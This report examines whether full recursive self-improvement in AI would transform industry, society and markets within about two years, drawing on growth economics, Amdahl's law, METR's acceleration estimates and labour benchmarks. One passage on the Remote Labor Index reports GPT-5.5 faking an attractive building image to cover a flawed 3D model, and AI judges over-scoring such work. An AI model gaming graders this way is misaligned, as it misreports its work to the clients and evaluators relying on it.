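# Would recursive self-improvement in AI quickly change industry, society and markets?

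## What the claim says and where AI self-improvement stands

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor, which then builds the next one, without needing human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could design even better machines, and the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it in the 2000s. The idea remained speculative for decades. By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies that make them, and how recursive self-improvement would affect everyone outside those companies had become a practical question.

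Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Most of the essay presents evidence that Claude already does a good deal of the work of building Claude. Near the end, however, Favaro and Clark write that "achieving recursive improvement alone does not suggest an immediate change" in industrial production, in how societies organise or in how markets function. Their examples are that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, allow an election before the constitution permits it, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. These examples reflect Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole.

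The examples fit the claim loosely. Elections are part of how societies organise, and perhaps friendship is too. But none of the examples shows why a factory or a stock exchange could not change quickly, so the parts of the claim about industry and markets need separate arguments.

The claim also depends heavily on the words "alone" and "immediate". Suppose self-improving AI arrives, capable robots follow a year later, and the two together transform manufacturing. The claim would still be true, because self-improvement *alone* did not do it. Favaro and Clark expect roughly this. Just before the passage, they write that robotics "might quickly follow", with increasing returns at decreasing cost, and that better AI might speed up building in the physical world and make clinical trials more productive. "Immediate" is even vaguer, because they attach no period to it. If the claim rules out only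 changes within a week, it is safe but not very interesting, since hardly anyone thinks steelworks would change that soon after a breakthrough in a data centre.

In this report, "quickly" means within about two years of full recursive self-improvement, and "full" means that AI research no longer needs any human researcher. The two-year cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes the claim testable.

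A few weeks earlier, Clark wrote in *Import AI 458*, an issue of his personal newsletter built around a lecture at Oxford, that recursive self-improvement "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world" and could begin within two years. This sounds quite different from the essay, but the two statements are compatible, since the newsletter is about the size of the change and the essay is about its timing. Clark expects autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue in November 2027, two-legged robots doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, and AI systems that design their own successors only in December 2028. On this timeline, some of the change in production and markets comes before that last step and does not depend on it.

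Anthropic also has a financial stake in these claims. Tom's Hardware noted that the essay's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public. The share-offering document, the S-1, followed in late October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company, whose expected value tops $1 trillion, also discloses that self-improving models could pass their flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too fast for proper evaluation. The company gains if investors believe that the loop will close soon, and if the public believes that daily life will not be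 upended when it does. The passage supports both beliefs, which is a reason to check it against other evidence.

### Why a closed loop need not mean an explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. The economists Cunningham and colleagues note that, in the loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology humans have had. Favaro and Clark use it much more narrowly, to mean the full automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use neither definition and instead define two other terms. A *self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stop growing. An *intelligence explosion* is a stronger condition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

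Good did not distinguish between these. He wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." The economists' model shows where this inference fails.

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Research produces improvements in A at some rate per year. The model turns on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Here it is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to A itself, and it has two parts:

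total elasticity = direct effect of A on further improvements + (effect of AI capabilities on improvements × effect of A on capabilities)

The first part is how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The second is the loop itself, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. When outside inputs are fixed, progress accelerates only if the two parts add up to more than 1.

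If a laboratory has no people in it and the total is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency makes improvements arrive twice as fast. But they add to a base four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves even though the laboratory has full recursive self-improvement. A total of 0.5 is plausible. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that the direct effect is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Whether the AI loop adds enough to make up the difference is an empirical question, and it may not if experiments need chips that the laboratory doesn't have.

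Conversely, the condition doesn't require human researchers to leave, so a company full of them could pass the threshold if its AI tools were good enough.

Getting from acceleration to explosion takes another assumption, that the elasticity stays above 1 by some fixed margin. In the equation, A then becomes infinite at a definite date. But elasticities can fall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If a kernel already works at 50 percent efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double that efficiency. Gains of this sort produce a growth spurt that then fades. Acceleration can also continue forever without an explosion. If the growth rate of A rises only with the logarithm of A, progress keeps speeding up but A remains finite at every date.

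### How near the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to quantify the condition. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from results on dozens of benchmarks. They express the condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The first of the three factors is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this factor is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The second is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which is estimated at 6.5 from the slope of the capabilities index against the logarithm of training compute. The third is the increase in research productivity per index point, which nobody has measured well. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if this third factor is greater than 1/6.5, or about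 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to reach that threshold.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not shown any clear benefit from AI help in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over about the same period, Anthropic staff went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold gain in output. That is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16), which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

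The authors rightly call this calibration very rough. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff, who were comparing work with a different model, Mythos Preview, to work with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The most straightforward meaning of the number is that AI help is worth as much as having staff do everything, meetings included, at four times the speed. Redwood Research judged this very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the median respondent put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

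All of that lowers the estimate, but the threshold can move too. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. Replacing three with ten in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which puts the 9 percent above it. The finding that the figure is below the threshold is therefore weak, because changing one disputed input can reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the return per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

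More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. (It is not wholly independent of the calibration, as Cunningham works at METR.) METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Their central judgment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

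METR guesses that AI's help with AI development accounts for a majority, perhaps 80 percent, of the faster improvement in Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so cannot explain the change. It also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it does not put much trust in its latest view.

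For now, AI mostly assists with AI research, and humans remain in charge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the strongest internal model say they are about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. On the economists' formula, a true doubling of research productivity would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the newer model is less than about 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. But these figures come from informal Slack polls, and a researcher's output is only one input to research. If staff report doing twelve times as much while the models improve only twice as fast, either something else is holding the work back or staff are overestimating, and probably both are true.

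Economists call an acceleration self-sustaining if it happens with outside inputs held fixed. A doubled pace at a company whose computing power keeps growing also does not yet show that kind of acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. His reasons are plausible, but the company's earlier public statement does not help its case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public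 in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

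Readers have drawn very different conclusions. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He finds the situation grim but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Sceptics can point to the same report. When METR counted models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, as Bot Mutiny notes, possibly because Anthropic's early scores understated its models and made later progress look faster. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The easy gains may also run out. Better algorithms may help only with more training compute, which requires data centres,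 and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition blocked in the first quarter of 2026.

The evidence suggests that AI does speed up research that people still direct, but it is unclear by how much. It does not show whether or when the loop will close, meaning that AI systems build their successors without human researchers. The rest of this report assumes that the loop does close, and counts the two years from that point. The date still matters in one respect, because many more robots and chips would probably already be in place if the loop closed in 2040 than if it closed in 2027.

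## Whether better AI research makes AI better at everything else

Few people outside the AI industry have any use for a better training algorithm. An insurer or a shipping company notices AI progress only when models get better at insurance or shipping. Full recursive self-improvement therefore changes the wider economy only if models that are better at AI research are also better at other work.

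It is easy to miss this step if a single number stands for everything AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues split that number in two. Narrow capability, C₁, is skill at improving AI algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, is skill that raises economic output, Y. Both depend on algorithmic efficiency, A, but only the narrow kind feeds back into it:

A → C₁ → further improvements in A

A → C₂ → Y

Algorithmic progress still accelerates when the total elasticity exceeds 1, but the feedback loop now involves only C₁, so the condition doesn't depend on C₂. An AI company could exceed the 15 percent threshold and speed up its own research indefinitely while its models improved only slowly at everything else.

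Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which C₂ rises when A rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of C₂ is the growth rate of A multiplied by this pass-through. If the pass-through stays constant, any acceleration in A carries over in full. But it may change as algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, the *superelasticity*: the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 percent. The condition for broad capability to accelerate is then

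total elasticity of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total elasticity is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Each doubling of A makes A grow about 15 percent faster (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15) but cuts the pass-through by about 19 percent (2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81). After ten doublings, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but the pass-through is an eighth of its starting value, so broad capability grows half as fast. The economy still gains from AI because broad capability is still growing, but people outside the laboratory would see progress slow while algorithms improved fast enough for insiders to call it a takeoff.

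The pass-through could fall because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. More scaling may be enough for AI to overtake researchers at tuning algorithms, while a shortage of suitable data keeps it below human level at other practical work. For capabilities in general, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is near zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the index's benchmarks mostly contain easily graded tasks, so it provides little evidence about C₂.

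The clean division is also a simplification, as the economists acknowledge. A "narrow" acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to much of mathematics and most coding, which are worth a lot of money on their own.

### Work that is hard to grade

AI companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the better scores. Scoring is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code, but hard for a negotiation or a business strategy, where the result may take a year to appear and may depend heavily on luck.

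Most AI research is easy to check, as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI models can practise research by training very small models, and a researcher who wants to halve training time can see when she is halfway there, which a mathematician looking for a proof often can't. Greenblatt considers judgment about very large experiments the hardest part to check, because a company can afford only a few of them.

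Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, is less convinced that even AI research fits this pattern. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. If Lambert is right, the self-improvement loop may produce models that score better on tests but disappoint their users.

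The dispute about grading reflects an older one, dating back at least to the 1980s, about how many separate skills make up intelligence. If intelligence is mainly a few general methods of learning, a system with better methods will learn accounting faster as well as algebra. If it is mainly a large stock of particular methods, someone has to do the work for each field separately. People who are good at maths tend to be good at other difficult jobs, which seems to favour general methods, but they may simply have brains that apply the same stock of methods faster and more reliably. In that case, a law firm could sensibly hire people with high maths marks but would gain little by sending its existing lawyers on a maths course. Training an AI on maths and code is more like sending it on the course, so on this view even an explosion in those skills could take decades to spread through the economy.

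The analogy is weaker than it looks for language models, because they are trained on text about nearly every field before they start practising maths. Greenblatt reasonably says it is hard to find a kind of intellectual work, even one that is hard to grade, in which models have not improved a great deal since GPT-4. But companies also added computing power and data of all kinds over those years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice on checkable tasks.

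### Who would teach the models everything else

How companies spend their money gives the sceptics some support. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A week later Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed to the supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argued that this approach would be a waste of effort if a humanlike learner were close.

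The environments can be very specific. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A data firm hires someone who does such deals to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this from an industry that the post estimates at $10 billion.

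Greenblatt doubts that human experts are the main reason AI has improved. He estimates that AI companies spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data, and thinks progress would have been much the same with a quarter of the recent expert data. He thinks companies got better at knowing which training environments to build, and AI already does much of the building. Patel replied that oil is about 1.5 percent of GDP and the economy would still stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if little is spent on it, but that doesn't show that expert data is essential. A more useful, direct test would compare a model trained with today's methods and few experts to one trained with 2024 methods and many experts. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well.

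By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He now uses the sceptics' observation about practice environments to argue against them. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a person. Many such researchers could build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist today.

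This argument is better than simply appealing to general intelligence, because it works even if intelligence is a large collection of separate skills. Every field would need its own training, but there would be enough engineers to supply it. But engineers also need to know what good work in the field looks like. Someone who has never worked in a chip factory can't write sound criteria for grading how one is run, and making a million copies of that person doesn't help. AI agents could interview the people who do know, as invertedpassion suggests, though experts often can't explain their work clearly enough for someone else to grade it.

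Greenblatt's preferred route avoids some of this. Developers could train models in a wide range of unfamiliar situations where success depends on working out what is going on, so that the models learn how to learn. Such a model could start at the chipmaker TSMC knowing little about its processes and pick them up on the job. He sees early signs of this in programming. After an hour with a large unfamiliar codebase, current models can understand it as well as a person might after a few weeks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps managed the equivalent of a day. Current models still fall well short of someone who has worked on the code for two years. This evidence is encouraging, but programming is a favourable case because code is easy to test.

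Cunningham and colleagues say narrow progress could quickly become broad if a narrow system trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model while it works. They also consider it plausible that research agents will make steady gains on benchmarks but miss this kind of breakthrough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel accepts that models are less productive today because they lack certain learning abilities.

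Favaro and Clark expect research skill to carry over to other sciences. This is most plausible for sciences that rely largely on computation. Cunningham and colleagues mention computational chemistry, where breakthroughs could lead to new materials while messier fields progress slowly.

Greenblatt's median date for full automation of AI research is around 2030 or 2031. He expects AI to beat people at all jobs, including ones it must learn from scratch, probably within a year after that. That would be well within the two years that count as "quickly" in this report, whereas the sceptical view implies it would take decades.

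### Proofs and paid work

AI can be much better at mathematics, where proofs can be checked, than at other skills. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yet the same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Success at the hardest maths is therefore not a reliable guide to how well AI will do ordinary office work.

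A better guide is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the median cost was $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

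*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI agent could complete 2.5 percent of the test's freelance jobs when it came out in October 2025. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators could score only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but its rate would be 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the others.

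A sixfold rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to maths and coding, but the best agent still failed to match the professional on about five projects in six. Pass-or-fail scoring may also exaggerate the speed of progress, because an agent that improves steadily will score almost nothing until it nears the professional standard, and then its score will rise fast. Scale AI also publishes a relative rating that measures improvement short of a pass.

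The evaluators' test of AI judges produced the most awkward result for Patel's argument. When AI judges replaced human ones, they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software and inspect it, the sort of work current agents do worst. Even if automated engineers built a million architecture environments, models would learn to fake pictures in them if the graders rewarded attractive ones.

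The AI judges did at least rank the models correctly, so training on comparisons between attempts might still work. But ranking models over 240 projects is easier than ranking two floor plans, because errors on single projects tend to average out.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work closer to a salaried job. They gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent of the marks. In an earlier trial by the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task taken from his own job. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how fast AI improved. A score of 65 percent also doesn't mean AI can do 65 percent of the job,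 because a research plan missing a third of its requirements may be useless.

Measures of messier work are still crude. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending machines, AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. It treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

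Scores in fields that no one has trained AI for would be more informative than further records in maths. If Greenblatt is right, each new generation should improve on unfamiliar jobs about as much as on familiar ones, and agents should need less and less time to learn a new workplace. If the sceptics are right, paid-work scores should rise mainly where companies have bought practice environments, and stall elsewhere while maths and coding improve quickly. Patel could be right even if scores rise only where there are environments, as long as AI can build and grade new ones without experts. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show which of them is right, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

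For now, the results best fit the view that improvements in AI research carry over to other tasks only partly and after a considerable lag. A new model doesn't always bring these gains. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression.

Narrow AI skills can also force changes on the rest of the economy without transferring to other tasks. The same issue reports that US security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The details were still unclear when Mowshowitz wrote, but banks and shops rely on encryption, so the move could affect them even if AI can't do their accounts.

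The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, work that requires direct contact with clients and any project whose quality takes a long time to judge, so even a perfect score would leave much of the economy untested.

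## How the slowest step limits the gain

An AI that could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index would still speed up only some of the steps in building a bridge or bringing a drug to patients. Amdahl's law, the rule behind Favaro and Clark's examples, gives the resulting speedup of the whole process.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a computer gets with more processors. Take any process and call its total duration 1. Suppose a new technology speeds up a share p of it by a factor of s. That part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up, S, is the old duration divided by the new one:

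S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

If nothing can shorten six years of a ten-year project, p is 0.4. If AI does the other four years of work ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years, which is 1.56 times as fast as before. Unlimited intelligence would save less than five more months, bringing the project to six years, or 1.67 times as fast as before.

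The formula limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at the same time. If AI could do four years of thinking almost instantly, a company with enough money and laboratories could start a thousand projects at once. It would have no results after two years and a thousand after six, so anyone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had had no effect.

Anthropic has run into the same limit itself. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic also reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. To take invented numbers, suppose writing code takes 60 percent of the time and reviewing it takes 40 percent. Writing eight times as fast would make the whole process 2.1 times as fast, and even instant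 writing would make it only 2.5 times as fast. With writing eight times as fast and review time halved, the process would be 3.6 times as fast.

This arithmetic may also explain part of why Anthropic staff report twelvefold productivity while the pace of the company's models has only doubled. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. The two figures can therefore both be true, though nobody has shown that 55 percent is the right share.

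The same thing has happened outside AI research. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the difficulty shifted from finding flaws to patching them. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, received about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week and struggling to add capacity.

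### From time to output

Amdahl's law assumes that every step has to happen, but in an economy, a business that is short of one input can often use more of another. A builder who can't find bricklayers may buy prefabricated walls. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of machines, firms use σ percent more machines per worker, where σ is the elasticity between machines and workers.

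A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, links σ to output. Let X be the work AI does, Z everything else that production needs, and Y output. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½/X + ½/Z)

When X and Z both equal 1, Y is also 1. If X becomes infinite while Z stays at 1, the first term in the denominator disappears and Y rises to 2, so infinite AI only doubles output. This is Amdahl's law again, with p equal to one half and X in place of s.

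If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the AI term grows without limit instead of disappearing, so output has no ceiling. With σ at 2, output is (½√X + ½√Z)², and a hundred times as much AI gives about thirty times as much output. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level while Z stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the AI input | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
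| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

Discussions of AI and growth often focus on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, which determines whether the gain has a ceiling. But at an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters for decades. For the first few years after recursive self-improvement begins, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9 matters much more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.

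In the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI work cuts AI's share of income from 50 percent to 9 percent, because the price of AI work falls more than tenfold. The economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and sectors that are hard to improve take up more of it.

### What economists make of weak links

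Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of recursive self-improvement to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2017 worked out when automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Baumol's effect works against this acceleration, because as machines take over more tasks, growth depends increasingly on the essential tasks that are still slow.

Charles Jones now calls these tasks *weak links*. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but someone has to decide which one. American growth stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electric light, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could well break this pattern,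 but only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

The name comes from a theory of production that the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A brittle rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed and destroyed the shuttle, although its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, applies the idea to software. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would raise output by about 2 percent.

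Jones also gives an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of all economic inputs. GDP rises by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. This seems surprisingly small, but it depends heavily on the elasticity. The formula above gives 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.2, though Jones may not have calculated it that way, and 100 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Someone who accepts the idea of weak links could reasonably accept either figure.

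Most of the gain also comes late. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if half of all inputs become unlimited, rises tenfold if 90 percent do, and rises a hundredfold if 99 percent do. An economy could therefore automate most of its work without growing much, then grow enormously as machines took over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, but weak links slow the production of both goods and ideas. In an earlier version, output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise be. Jones writes in his slides that growth could explode, but slowly, and Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises the result as possible explosive growth after a delay of 75 years.

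The delay depends on how fast machines take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. At that rate, the economy would double in under six years. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the two camps differ largely because economists take weak links seriously as a constraint.

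The 75 years are a poor guide to a world with full recursive self-improvement, because Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model to data from decades in which people did nearly all the inventing. They also call their numbers preliminary. But the weak-link argument does not depend on the calibration. Even if automation moves ten times as fast as it used to, the large gains will not come until the last hard tasks are automated.

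Jones warns that weak links, which delay the gains from AI, may bring its risks forward, because someone who breaks a single link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system. The ten thousand vulnerabilities waiting for patches make this a practical concern. Breaking an important system may be the easiest way for narrow AI skills to change markets within months.

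### When feedback beats the bottleneck

Other economists get much faster growth from similar assumptions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help people write software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

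The test for this condition uses a table, or matrix, of how much a 1 percent advance in each field raises the rate of improvement in every other field and in itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, must exceed 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent advance in either software or chips raises that field's own rate of improvement by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. Either field alone would slow down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both advance by 1 percent, each one's rate of improvement rises by 1.1 percent, so both accelerate. Looking for a bottleneck in one field at a time can therefore give the wrong answer.

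In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They add that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

Six years is far shorter than Jones's 75, but it is still three times the two-year limit for "quickly", and most of the change would come near the end. In the simplest equation with a singularity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. After two years, the time left would have fallen from six years to four, so growth would be only 1.5 times its starting rate. The simulation is more complicated, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a real explosion could look unimpressive after two years.

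The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these economic models neglect how long each feedback loop takes, and that a true singularity is harder to reach than they suggest. If each new generation of AI needs at least six months, at most four generations fit into two years, however much better each one is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite.

Loops that involve physical things are slower than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, about 65 percent for the loop through better chip technology, and about 80 percent for the loop through producing more chips. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depends on factories, which take far longer to build than a new algorithm takes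 to write.

### Can thinking replace chips?

AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. With full recursive self-improvement, thinking becomes abundant. If it can replace experiments, the software loop may improve AI explosively without new chips. Otherwise, the automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. Researchers have tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power, which is called the elasticity of substitution.

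In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give the conditions for an explosion in terms of φ, the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress, and λ, the return to more research effort. The value of λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which they find fairly implausible because algorithms would then improve explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help.

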